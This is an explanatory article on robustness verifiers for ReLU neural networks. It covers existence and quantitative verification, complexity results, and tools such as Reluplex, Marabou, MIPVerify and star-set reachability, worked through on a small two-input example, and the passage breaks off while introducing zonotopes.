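# Robustness verifiers for full-precision neural networks: finding a misclassified input and counting them

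## What does a robustness verifier check?

A robustness verifier is a program that takes a trained neural network, an input the network classifies correctly, and a set of small changes to that input, and tries to prove that no change in the set alters the network's answer. A network that does well on test data can still misclassify an input after a change too small for a person to notice. A proof rules this out for every change in the set, not only the ones that were tested.

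Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft was an early application. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined 45 prototype networks that read sensor data about a nearby aircraft and advise whether to turn. They proved that, for certain inputs, small changes to the sensor data do not affect the advice.

Most verifiers report only whether the set contains a misclassified input. Fewer measure how many it contains, or how probable such inputs are.

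### The network, the margin and the region

Robustness verifiers typically check a feedforward ReLU classifier. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each layer multiplies its input list v by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of biases b, and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to every result, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. The layer's output is therefore ReLU(Wv + b). The last layer normally leaves out the ReLU and produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

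ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so the whole network is piecewise linear, a property much of the field relies on. For any fixed choice of which neurons are on (positive) and which are off (zero), the scores are a linear function of the input.

Write f_i(x) for the score of class i on input x, and y for the correct class. The margin is the correct score minus the best of the others:

m(x) = f_y(x) − max f_i(x), taken over all classes i other than y

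The network classifies x correctly if the margin is positive and incorrectly if it is negative. A margin of zero is a tie. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) counts a tie as a failure, while *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) counts a failure only when a wrong class scores strictly higher than the correct one. The choice rarely matters in practice because ties usually occur only on the thin boundary between classes.

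The set of allowed changes is the perturbation region. In the most common version, every coordinate of the input may move up or down by at most ε, independently of the others:

B(x0, ε) = {x : |x_j − x0_j| ≤ ε for every coordinate j}

This region is a box centred on the original input x0. For a 28-by-28 greyscale image, the box has 784 dimensions and 2^784 corners, so checking even the corners one by one is infeasible. Other regions limit the total change or the number of pixels that may change.

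The user chooses ε, and a verdict means little without it. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of 39 verification methods, that a verdict for a tiny region is weak evidence of how robust the network is, while a large region may contain inputs so different from the original that a different answer is reasonable. The verdict also applies to only one input. A network can be robust around one photograph and fail around the next, so researchers usually report the share of test inputs around which they could prove robustness.

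### Full-precision, quantized and binarized networks

The formulas above treat weights and scores as real numbers, but a full-precision network uses floating-point numbers, usually of 32 bits each, which can only approximate most real numbers. Most verifiers for such networks analyze the real-number version and ignore rounding errors, so they can occasionally give a wrong verdict.

A quantized network stores its numbers in far fewer bits to save memory, time and power. An 8-bit fixed-point format with four bits after the binary point can represent only the 256 multiples of 1/16 from −8 to 7.9375. The network rounds its results to these values and clips any that fall outside the range. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, cite Tesla's Autopilot hardware as a system designed for 8-bit networks. The extreme case is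 a binarized network, in which each weight and activation takes one of two values.

The same trained weights therefore define different functions depending on the arithmetic. Henzinger and colleagues stress that a proof about the real-number version guarantees nothing about the 8-bit version, so quantized networks need their own verifiers.

A 2020 hardness result by Henzinger and colleagues suggested that verification is harder in principle for networks quantized to few bits than for exact ones. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, attribute the extra difficulty to the richer logical language in which the 2020 result stated its properties. They show that for linear conditions, such as one score exceeding another, looking for a violating input is NP-complete for both exact and quantized networks. Roughly, this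 means that checking a proposed counterexample is quick, but every known method of finding one can take time exponential in the size of the network.

### Two questions about one region

In existence verification, the question is whether the region contains any misclassified input:

Is there an x in B(x0, ε) with m(x) < 0?

Such an x is a counterexample, and if none exists, the network is robust on the region. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) uses an equivalent formulation: find the minimum of the margin over the region. If that minimum is positive, the network classifies every input in the region correctly.

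Researchers evaluate these tools on this question. In the annual competition, a tool earns ten points for either a correct proof or a valid counterexample (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). It earns no more when a region is full of counterexamples than when the region contains only one. The competition's terms come from logic solvers and can confuse newcomers, because "sat" means that a counterexample exists and "unsat" means that the property holds.

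Quantitative verification concerns the size of the misclassified set. The quantity of interest is the violation rate, a name that Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, gave to the ratio

violation rate = size of {x in B(x0, ε) : m(x) < 0} ÷ size of B(x0, ε)

"Size" can mean several things. Marzari and colleagues lay a fine grid over the region and count grid points. For real-valued inputs, the natural measure is volume. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) allows a wide range of probability distributions over the inputs, so that likely inputs count more than unlikely ones. Volume is the special case in which all inputs are equally likely.

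An exact violation rate by volume also shows whether a counterexample exists. The margin of a ReLU network changes continuously, so if it is negative at one point of the box, it is also negative in a small neighbourhood, and the rate is above zero. An estimated rate of "about zero" is compatible with both perfect robustness and a small region of counterexamples.

### A network with two inputs

A very small network makes the difference concrete. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden neurons:

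h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

The score of the correct class is a constant t, and the score of the only other class is h1 + h2. The margin is therefore

m(x) = t − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

The perturbation region is the unit square, that is, all points within ε = 0.5 of the centre (0.5, 0.5). At the centre, both neurons output zero and the margin is t, so the network classifies the original input correctly for any positive t.

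The minimum of the margin over the square is t − 1, because the two neurons' outputs sum to at most 1 there. When both neurons are on, their sum is (x1 + x2 − 1) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1 − 1, which is at most 1 on the square. When only one is on, the sum is either x1 + x2 − 1 or x1 − x2, and neither exceeds 1. When both are off, the sum is zero. The sum equals 1 at every point of the right-hand edge, where x1 = 1 and the neurons output x2 and 1 − x2.

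| t | Smallest margin | Existence verdict | Violation rate by area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | robust | 0 |
| 0.95 | −0.05 | not robust | 2.6 percent |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | not robust | 14.1 percent |

The point (1, 0.5) is a counterexample at both t = 0.95 and t = 0.75. An existence verifier may return this point and the same verdict for both networks, although one misclassifies more than five times as much of the square as the other.

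The choice of measure can also change the violation rate greatly. Floating-point numbers are denser near zero. Of the roughly 1.07 billion 32-bit values between 0 and 1, fewer than 0.4 percent lie above 0.75. At t = 0.75, every misclassified point has x1 above 0.75. Counting pairs of floating-point numbers would therefore give a violation rate below 0.4 percent for a network that misclassifies 14.1 percent of the area.

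Trained networks show the same kind of gap. In *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, Downing, Eiers and colleagues compared two quantized networks that detect Parkinson's disease from 22 measurements of a patient's voice. They varied two of the measurements over all 33 possible values each, giving a region of 1,089 inputs. Network A misclassified 12 of them and network B 273, but a yes-or-no verifier would have reported both as not robust. Over 11 such regions, however, B classified an average of 95.4 percent of inputs correctly and A only 90.4 percent. The violation rate for a single region is therefore a poor basis for choosing between networks, even when the count is exact.

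### Sound, complete and probably sound

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verification algorithm as sound if every property it predicts to be true is true. A tool that reports bounds on a violation rate is sound if the true rate always lies within them. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound.

A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches either a proof or a counterexample. Tjeng and colleagues note that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, because some of its runs end without a result. Unlike an incomplete verifier, it would always resolve those cases if allowed to run long enough.

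Tools that rely on random samples give a weaker guarantee. They are probably sound, meaning that their answers are correct with at least a stated probability. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) lets the user set that probability, along with a tolerance around the violation rate. A typical result would be that the network's violation rate is below 0.1 percent, with 99 percent confidence. The confidence level means that an unlucky draw of samples causes the procedure to give a wrong answer in at most one run in a hundred.

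Even if a verifier's algorithm is sound, bugs in its code can lead it to report false proofs. Zhou and colleagues tested four established verifiers on regions where they had planted counterexamples. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT reported proofs for some of these regions because a library they both use mishandled one kind of pooling layer. The library's developers have since fixed the error. A 2023 version of a third tool, Marabou, also reported false proofs, for reasons that remain unclear. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect result, such as a false proof, and none for "unknown", according to Ladner and colleagues.

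### Why a failed attack proves nothing

An attack is a search for a counterexample. The usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in the region and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the margin falls fastest, moving the point back into the region if the step left it. After some number of steps, it restarts from another random point.

A successful attack is conclusive because anyone can check it by running the network on the input it found. The competition uses this check to resolve disagreements. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a violation, the organizers place the burden of proof on the tool reporting the violation and run the network on its counterexample.

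A failed attack shows only that the points it visited were correctly classified. In the two-input network, both neurons are off in the left-hand quarter of the square, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), and the margin is t everywhere in it. An attack that starts there has no downhill direction to follow and stays where it is, even at t = 0.75. Random restarts solve this problem here because the margin falls towards the right-hand edge in the other three quarters. For a network with thousands of inputs, nobody knows in advance how many restarts would be enough.

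Tjeng and colleagues measured how often an attack fails to find a counterexample that exists. They used a handwritten-digit classifier trained to resist perturbations and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The PGD attack found misclassified versions of 39.22 percent of the test images. Their exact solver found them for 48.98 percent and proved that the rest had none, so PGD missed counterexamples for nearly one image in ten. The result is from 2017, and attacks have improved since.

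In a newer and harsher test of attacks, Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks to misclassify ten chosen points each by a narrow margin and to withstand attacks everywhere else. Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 were found by neither PGD, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, nor AutoAttack, which combines several attack strategies. In the two networks where they measured this distance, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from correctly classified inputs, in regions with ε of 0.5 and 0.2. The results show that even a very heavy attack can miss a counterexample, but not how often attacks fail on ordinary networks, because these networks were built to make counterexamples hard to find.

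Attacks and proofs can still work together. Baluta and colleagues describe how both bound the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, with a successful attack giving an upper limit and a sound proof giving a lower one. In the two-input network with t = 0.95, the counterexample (1, 0.5) shows that a change of 0.5 is enough to cause an error, a proof for ε = 0.4 would show that 0.4 is not, and the true threshold is 0.475. Baluta and colleagues also illustrate that this distance and the violation rate can rank networks in opposite orders, because a network whose nearest counterexample is further away may still misclassify more of the region.

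### The families of tools

Exact solvers, such as Reluplex and the mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues, translate the network and the condition m(x) < 0 into a system of constraints. They then search through the on and off states of only the unstable neurons, whose input can have either sign within the region. These solvers are complete but slow on large networks.

Bounding methods give up completeness for speed. They propagate bounds on the input region through the network layer by layer to compute a lower bound on the margin. If this lower bound is positive, the network is robust in that region. A negative lower bound is inconclusive, because the network may be fragile or the bound may be loose.

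When the bound is inconclusive, branch and bound splits the problem, either by cutting the region into smaller boxes or by fixing a neuron as on or off, and computes tighter bounds for each part. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, works this way. Many tools run an attack first, because if it finds a counterexample, they can skip the slower proof attempt. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant in the same competition, consists of just an attack followed by bounds.

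Sound quantitative methods compute the violation rate exactly or give guaranteed upper and lower bounds on it. The algorithm of Boetius and colleagues splits the region much as branch and bound does, but adds up the probability of the parts it has proved entirely correct or entirely misclassified. Some of the earliest counting tools handled only binarized networks. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) introduced one that translates such a network into a logical formula and approximately counts the formula's solutions, a technique known as model counting. The tool is "probably sound" because its guarantee is probabilistic.

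Sampling methods run the network on random inputs from the region and apply the laws of probability to the results. They need no access to the weights, and the number of samples they need does not depend on the size of the network. PROVERO, the tool of Baluta and colleagues, works this way. SobolBox, another 2026 entrant, also takes many samples, searching for the extremes of the network's outputs. It reports "unsat" when the extremes it has found stay within the allowed limits. Its developer describes those answers as high-confidence but unsound, and they do not earn the label "probably sound" because they come with no stated probability of being right.

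## How can a verifier decide a network exactly?

Exact verifiers rely on ReLU networks being piecewise linear. If the on/off pattern of the hidden neurons is fixed, the condition that a wrong class outscores the correct one is linear. Finding a point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with thousands of variables. A verifier could therefore solve one linear program for every on/off pattern. Any solution is a counterexample, and if no pattern has one, the network is robust.

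The two-input network has four on/off patterns. At t = 0.75, with both neurons on, a counterexample is any point of the square with x1 + x2 ≥ 1, x1 ≥ x2 and 2·x1 − 1 > 0.75. The point (1, 0.5) meets all three conditions. With both neurons off, the margin is 0.75 everywhere, so the linear program for that pattern has no solution.

The number of possible patterns doubles with every neuron, so a network with 300 hidden neurons has up to 2^300 patterns, a 91-digit number. Exact tools differ mainly in how they avoid checking most of them.

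### Why no known method is fast on every network

Existence verification is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues stated in 2017. This means that a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, and that a fast method for deciding whether one exists would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but the input is a list of real numbers, and Katz and colleagues did not show that a counterexample with a manageable number of digits always exists. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, closed this gap by using the on/off pattern as the evidence instead of the input. A single linear program then determines whether a given pattern contains a counterexample. An extended version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022),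 also gives the missing limit on the number of digits.

To show that the problem is hard, the proof turns a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the puzzle is to find true and false values that satisfy every clause at once. No known method does this quickly for all formulas. In the network, each of the n variables becomes an input x_i between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and "not x_i" becomes 1 − x_i. Sälzer and Lange need only one hidden layer, whose neurons combine into a single output:

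y = Σ [ReLU(½ − x_i) + ReLU(x_i − ½)] − Σ ReLU(1 − sum of the clause's three terms)

The sum on the left runs over the variables. It equals n/2 if every input is 0 or 1, and is less than n/2 if any input lies in between. The sum on the right runs over the clauses and subtracts a penalty for each clause whose terms add to less than 1. For "A or B or not C", the penalty is ReLU(C − A − B), which is 1 when A and B are false and C is true, and 0 for every other true/false assignment. The output y therefore reaches n/2 only at an assignment that satisfies the formula.

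To turn this into the robustness question of the previous section, suppose each clause has three different variables. If no assignment satisfies the formula, y never exceeds n/2 − 1, because rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 always leaves some clause false, and fractional inputs lower the left-hand sum by at least as much as they reduce that clause's penalty. Now take a classifier with the margin n/2 − ½ − y, and let the region be the box of all inputs between 0 and 1. The classifier is correct at the centre, where y is 0, and is wrong somewhere in the box exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT fast.

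Katz and colleagues originally tried to keep the inputs at 0 or 1 with a construction meant to accept only values very close to either, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it also accepts every value in between. Katz and colleagues corrected the construction in a 2021 version of their paper, and the theorem still holds.

Restricting the networks helps little. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and at most four neurons per layer. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) cites a result by Soltanalian that exact verification stays hard when every weight and bias receives a little random noise, so the hard cases don't depend on finely tuned weights. Sälzer and Lange show that limiting the number of ReLU neurons does help, since for any fixed limit the running time grows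 only polynomially with the rest of the network.

Proving robustness means showing that no counterexample exists. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) classes this problem as coNP-complete, which means, roughly, that a counterexample is always quick to check, but a proof that none exists may have to be extremely long. This is the worst case, and practical networks are often much easier to verify.

### Reluplex: repair first, split later

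Reluplex extends the simplex method, an algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a current value and lower and upper bounds for every variable, and all the equations hold at every step. If a variable is outside its bounds, simplex moves it back and adjusts other variables to keep the equations true. This may push another variable out of bounds, which simplex then corrects in the same way. If a variable is out of bounds and none of the variables it depends on can move in the direction needed to bring it back without leaving their own bounds, the problem has no solution.

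Simplex cannot handle ReLU directly because ReLU is not linear. Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, b for the value before the ReLU and f for the value after it, and at first does not require that f = max(0, b). Once all variables are within their bounds, it looks for a neuron that violates this equation and changes either b or f to satisfy it. This change can push a variable out of its bounds or violate the equation for another neuron, so the algorithm alternates between fixing bounds and fixing ReLUs.

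The two-input network at t = 0.75 makes a short example. Simplex works with "at least" rather than "more than", so the task here is to find a point of the square where f1 + f2 is at least 0.8, which means a margin of −0.05 or lower. One possible run is:

| Step | x1 | x2 | b1 | f1 | b2 | f2 | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | f1 + f2 is too small |
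| Raise f2 to 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | f2 does not match b2 |
| Raise b2 to 0.8 by raising x1 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | none |

The point (0.8, 0) is a counterexample, and the run never had to consider the two states of a neuron separately.

An unlucky choice can lead to repairs that keep undoing each other. If the solver starts by raising f1, it can reach the right-hand edge of the square at x2 = 0.8, where repairing one neuron breaks the other and x2 moves to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 without producing an answer. Reluplex counts the repairs to each neuron. When a neuron's count reaches five, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment, Reluplex splits the problem into one case with that neuron on and one with it off. Since every neuron can eventually be split, the algorithm always terminates with a definite answer.

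A proof of robustness usually needs some splits. At t = 1.2, a counterexample would need f1 + f2 ≥ 1.2. The bounds alone do not exclude this, because each neuron can reach 1 on its own. The solver can split on h1. If h1 is off, the sum is just f2, which is at most 1, so no split on h2 is needed. If h1 is on, splitting on h2 gives two cases, and the sum is at most 1 in both. The solver therefore checks three cases instead of four. The saving can be much larger in a bigger network, where fixing one neuron as on or off tightens the bounds on later ones. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10 percent of the neurons was often enough for the derived bounds to fix all the others.

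Reluplex also looks for the cause of each contradiction. If it has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that follows from the fifth, it can undo the last three at once without exploring their alternatives.

### The aircraft networks, and what Reluplex proved about them

The best-known test of exact verifiers is the set of 45 collision-avoidance networks from the previous section, prototypes for a system called ACAS Xu. ACAS Xu was designed around a lookup table that turned sensor measurements into advice. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a problem for certified aircraft hardware, so developers trained the networks, which take up less than 3 megabytes, to replace it.

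Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Two other quantities, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advice, determine which of the 45 networks to use. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score, unlike the classifiers described so far, which choose the highest. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total.

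Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems about two of the networks, all of which had a solution. Given four hours per problem, the logic solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, while Yices and MathSAT solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, solved three within about a second each but ran out of time whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds.

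They then checked ten safety properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time | Case splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The "clear of conflict" score stays below a fixed limit if the intruder is far away and much slower | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours for the proofs | 1,522,384 |
| A network never advises "clear of conflict" in a set of situations with the intruder directly ahead | 42 | all proved | 7.8 hours | 52,080 |
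| A network advises a strong right turn if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours | 58,914 |
| With large vertical separation and previous advice "weak left", a network advises "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample | 11.1 hours | 116,697 |

The counterexample in the last row confirmed an inconsistency between the network and the lookup table. Developers had already seen this inconsistency in simulations, and they planned to retrain the network.

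Robustness proofs took longer as the allowed input changes grew. For one of five test inputs, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.01 never altered the network's advice, and about four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1. For another input, it proved robustness to changes of up to 0.025 but found a counterexample when changes of up to 0.05 were allowed.

In 2017, these networks were an order of magnitude larger than any that earlier exact methods could handle. The run times are now only of historical interest, but 1.5 million splits over 41 networks is tiny compared with 2^300, which shows that a proof can take far less work in practice than the theoretical limit.

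### Marabou, the successor

Marabou, introduced in 2019, began as a new implementation of Reluplex, but its developers have since replaced much of the algorithm (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024, *Marabou 2.0*). The tool still solves linear constraints and splits cases, but between splits it now searches with DeepSoI by default. DeepSoI adds up how badly the current values violate all the ReLU constraints and tries to reduce this total to zero, whereas Reluplex repairs neurons one at a time. DeepSoI also prefers to split next on the neuron that most influences the total. Wu and colleagues report that it consistently outperforms the original Reluplex procedure.

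Marabou 2.0 made splitting faster by changing only the bounds on existing variables, whereas adding an equation would force the simplex engine to rebuild its table. By the developers' measurements, this change more than halves the engine's running time. Marabou also recomputes bounds layer by layer after every split, which often fixes more neurons.

Marabou can support a verdict of "robust" with a proof that a separate program checks. For each case it rules out, the solver records a combination of the equations that contradicts the variables' bounds. In the two-input network with both neurons on, adding the equations for f1 and f2 gives f1 + f2 = 2·x1 − 1. Since x1 is at most 1, the sum is at most 1 and cannot reach 1.2. A tree of such contradictions, one for each case, proves the whole result. Trusting the proof requires trusting the checker's arithmetic and the translation of the network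 into constraints, but not the solver's search. In 2024, some of Marabou's features, including parallel solving, did not yet work in this mode.

Researchers also continue to adapt the original algorithm. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies it to convolutional networks, the standard design for images.

### MIPVerify: one yes-or-no variable per unstable neuron

Mixed-integer programming adds whole-number variables to linear programs. MIPVerify, the tool of Tjeng and colleagues, uses such a variable to record whether a neuron is on. Suppose a neuron computes y = ReLU(z), and the verifier knows that z lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u throughout the region. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always on and y = z. If u is at most 0, it is always off and y = 0. Only an unstable neuron, with l below 0 and u above 0, needs a variable a that is either 0 or 1, together with four inequalities:

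y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u·a

y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 0, the third inequality forces y to 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0, as it should be for a neuron that is off. If a = 1, the fourth inequality becomes y ≤ z, which with the second gives y = z. The remaining inequalities never exclude a value that the network can produce, so the encoding is exact.

In the two-input network, both z1 = x1 + x2 − 1 and z2 = x1 − x2 range from −1 to 1 over the square. With l = −1 and u = 1, the complete encoding is:

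0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1

h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ x1 + x2 − 1, h1 ≤ a1, h1 ≤ x1 + x2 − a1

h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ x1 − x2, h2 ≤ a2, h2 ≤ x1 − x2 + 1 − a2

a1 and a2 are each 0 or 1

The solver searches for values with h1 + h2 > t, or equivalently minimizes the margin t − h1 − h2. At t = 0.75, it could return x1 = 1, x2 = 0.5, a1 = a2 = 1 and h1 = h2 = 0.5, a counterexample with margin −0.25.

As long as the bounds l and u are correct, they do not affect the answer, but they strongly affect how long the solver takes. The solver first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an ordinary linear program that is easier to satisfy than the real problem. If this program contains no counterexample, the proof is finished. Otherwise, the solver fixes one a at 0 and then at 1, and repeats the check in each case.

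With bounds of −1 and 1, the easier problem allows h1 + h2 to reach 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. With loose bounds of −10 and 10, it allows 10.5. At t = 1.2, neither pair of bounds gives an immediate proof. The solver needs five linear programs with the tight bounds and seven with the loose ones, because with the loose bounds it can't resolve the case where h1 is off until it fixes h2 too. These extra cases multiply in a network with hundreds of unstable neurons.

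*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes MIPVerify as an extension of NSVerify, an earlier tool that used one large constant in place of the bounds l and u. MIPVerify computes bounds for each neuron in stages. It starts with interval arithmetic, which is fast but gives loose bounds, and solves a linear program for a tighter bound only if the neuron still appears unstable.

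Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on a handwritten-digit classifier with 4,804 ReLU neurons. The full method averaged 3.5 seconds per image. When they computed the bounds over all valid images instead of only the perturbation region, the average rose to 58 seconds, not counting an hour of preparation. When they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of their absolute values, it rose to 4,598 seconds. Most of this time went into computing bounds, because each layer's loose constraints made the next layer's bounds harder to compute.

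Solving time depends more on the number of unstable neurons than on the total number of neurons. The classifier that took 3.5 seconds per image had 121 unstable neurons on average. Another with the same architecture, trained by a different method, had 546 and took 136 seconds. The largest network in the experiments had 107,496 ReLU neurons, yet the solver reached its 20-minute limit for only 0.31 percent of the images. The designers had trained this network to be easy to verify, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary networks of that size. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which builds on MIPVerify, gives its worst-case running time as exponential in the number of unstable neurons.

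On small digit classifiers, MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that causes an error, though the exact ratio is uncertain because the Reluplex times came from another group's experiments. Neither approach is always better. Wu and colleagues gave Marabou 2.0 the option to pass a problem to Gurobi as an integer program because Gurobi and their own solver tend to do well on different problems. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the newer tool α,β-CROWN still uses Tjeng and colleagues' integer programming encoding for smaller networks.

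### Star sets: computing every possible output

Constraint solvers search for one misclassified input, while exact reachability tools compute the full set of outputs the network can produce from the input region and check that set. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, and nnenum, from Stony Brook University, do this with star sets.

A star set consists of a centre point c, some direction vectors v_1, …, v_k and a list of linear inequalities on the coefficients α_1, …, α_k. It contains all points

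c + α_1·v_1 + … + α_k·v_k

whose coefficients satisfy the inequalities. For the unit square, c is (0.5, 0.5), the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both coefficients lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Each star set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions.

The weights and biases of a layer are easy to apply. The tool transforms c and the direction vectors and leaves the inequalities alone. It then processes the layer's ReLUs one neuron at a time:

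1. If the neuron is on throughout the set, nothing changes.
2. If it is off throughout the set, the tool sets that coordinate to zero.
3. If it can be either, the tool cuts the set in two along the plane where the neuron's input is zero, then sets the coordinate to zero in the half where the neuron is off.

A cut adds only one inequality to each half. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with an older method that stored polytopes in a more direct form. The older method needed slow conversions at every layer and timed out on most of the ACAS Xu networks.

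In the two-input network, h1 cuts the square along one diagonal and h2 along the other, leaving four triangles. The margin is linear on each, so the misclassified part is easy to find. At t = 0.75:

| Neurons on | Corners of the triangle | Margin | Misclassified part | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 | none | 0 |
| h1 | (0, 1), (1, 1), (0.5, 0.5) | 1.75 − x1 − x2 | x1 + x2 > 1.75 | 1.6 percent |
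| h2 | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 − x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 > 0.75 | 1.6 percent |
| both | (1, 0), (1, 1), (0.5, 0.5) | 1.75 − 2·x1 | x1 > 0.875 | 10.9 percent |

The exact result for a larger network is also a list of polytopes, and it can be very long. A layer with N neurons can produce up to 2^N sets, but most combinations of neuron states never occur within the region. For one ACAS Xu property, *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) reports between 39,810 and 471,882 polytopes per network across eleven of the networks.

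In the same comparison, NNV's exact mode took 27 seconds to prove the property on one network where it held, while Reluplex took 15,180 seconds. On the network with 471,882 polytopes, Reluplex found a counterexample in 14 seconds, but the comparison gives no result for NNV. A search can stop at the first counterexample, whereas full enumeration has to process every piece even if the first one contains an error.

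Tran and colleagues tested another property on all 45 networks. The exact star method took 23 minutes, Marabou 5.4 hours and Reluplex 7.9 hours. ReluVal, a branch-and-bound tool that splits the input region, took 7 minutes. The ACAS Xu networks suit this kind of splitting because they have only five inputs, so the ranking may not hold for networks that take images with hundreds of pixels.

Current tools use full enumeration sparingly. The paper *nnenum* describes a tool of the same name that tries fast approximate sets first and splits neurons only where these are too loose. Kaulen and colleagues report that in the 2025 competition, NNV first sampled inputs to look for a counterexample, then tried increasingly precise approximations, and used exact analysis only if these failed.

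Exact analysis can nevertheless find all the inputs in a region that the network misclassifies, which a constraint solver normally does not. The tool adds the inequality "the margin is negative" to each final star set, then applies the resulting limits on the coefficients to the original region. This works because a star set's coefficients mean the same thing at the network's input as at its output. Tran and colleagues describe this feature of NNV as producing a complete set of counterexamples. In the table above, this set consists of two triangles and a four-sided strip.

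A tool that has this set only needs to measure the set's volume. In two dimensions, this takes basic geometry, and the three areas add up to the violation rate of 14.1 percent. The pieces overlap only at their boundaries, so their volumes can be added in any number of dimensions. However, the volume of each piece becomes hard to compute exactly as the number of inputs grows.

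## How can a verifier prove robustness from bounds alone?

Bound propagation avoids the case splits that can make exact tools slow. For each layer, it replaces the exact set of possible values with a larger but simpler set that contains it, then uses the last of these sets to compute a lower bound on the margin. A negative bound is inconclusive because it may come from values in these sets that the network never produces.

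### Interval arithmetic

The simplest such set is a separate range for each neuron. To find the lowest possible input to a neuron, the verifier uses the lower limit of every incoming value with a positive weight and the upper limit of every incoming value with a negative weight. Swapping the upper and lower limits gives the highest possible input. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both ends of the input range gives the range of the neuron's output. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

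In the two-input network, both neurons' inputs range from −1 to 1 over the unit square, so both outputs range from 0 to 1. The margin t − h1 − h2 is therefore at least t − 2. At t = 1.2, this bound is −0.8, although the true minimum is 0.2 and the network is robust.

The bound is loose because interval arithmetic does not account for both neurons depending on the same inputs. h1 equals 1 only at the corner (1, 1), and h2 equals 1 only at the corner (1, 0), but interval arithmetic adds the two maxima as if they could occur together. In a deep network, loose ranges in one layer make the next layer's ranges even looser.

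The same calculation also gives an upper limit on the margin. Boetius and colleagues explain that if this limit is negative, the network misclassifies every input in the region, so it is not robust there.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope preserves some of the connections that intervals lose. It is a star set whose coefficients each range from −1 to 1, with no further inequalities. Every value in the network becomes a constant plus multiples of shared terms e1, e2 and so on, each between −1 and 1. For the unit square, x1 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5·e2, so the inputs to the two neurons are:

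x1 + x2 − 1 = 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2

x1 − x2 = 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2

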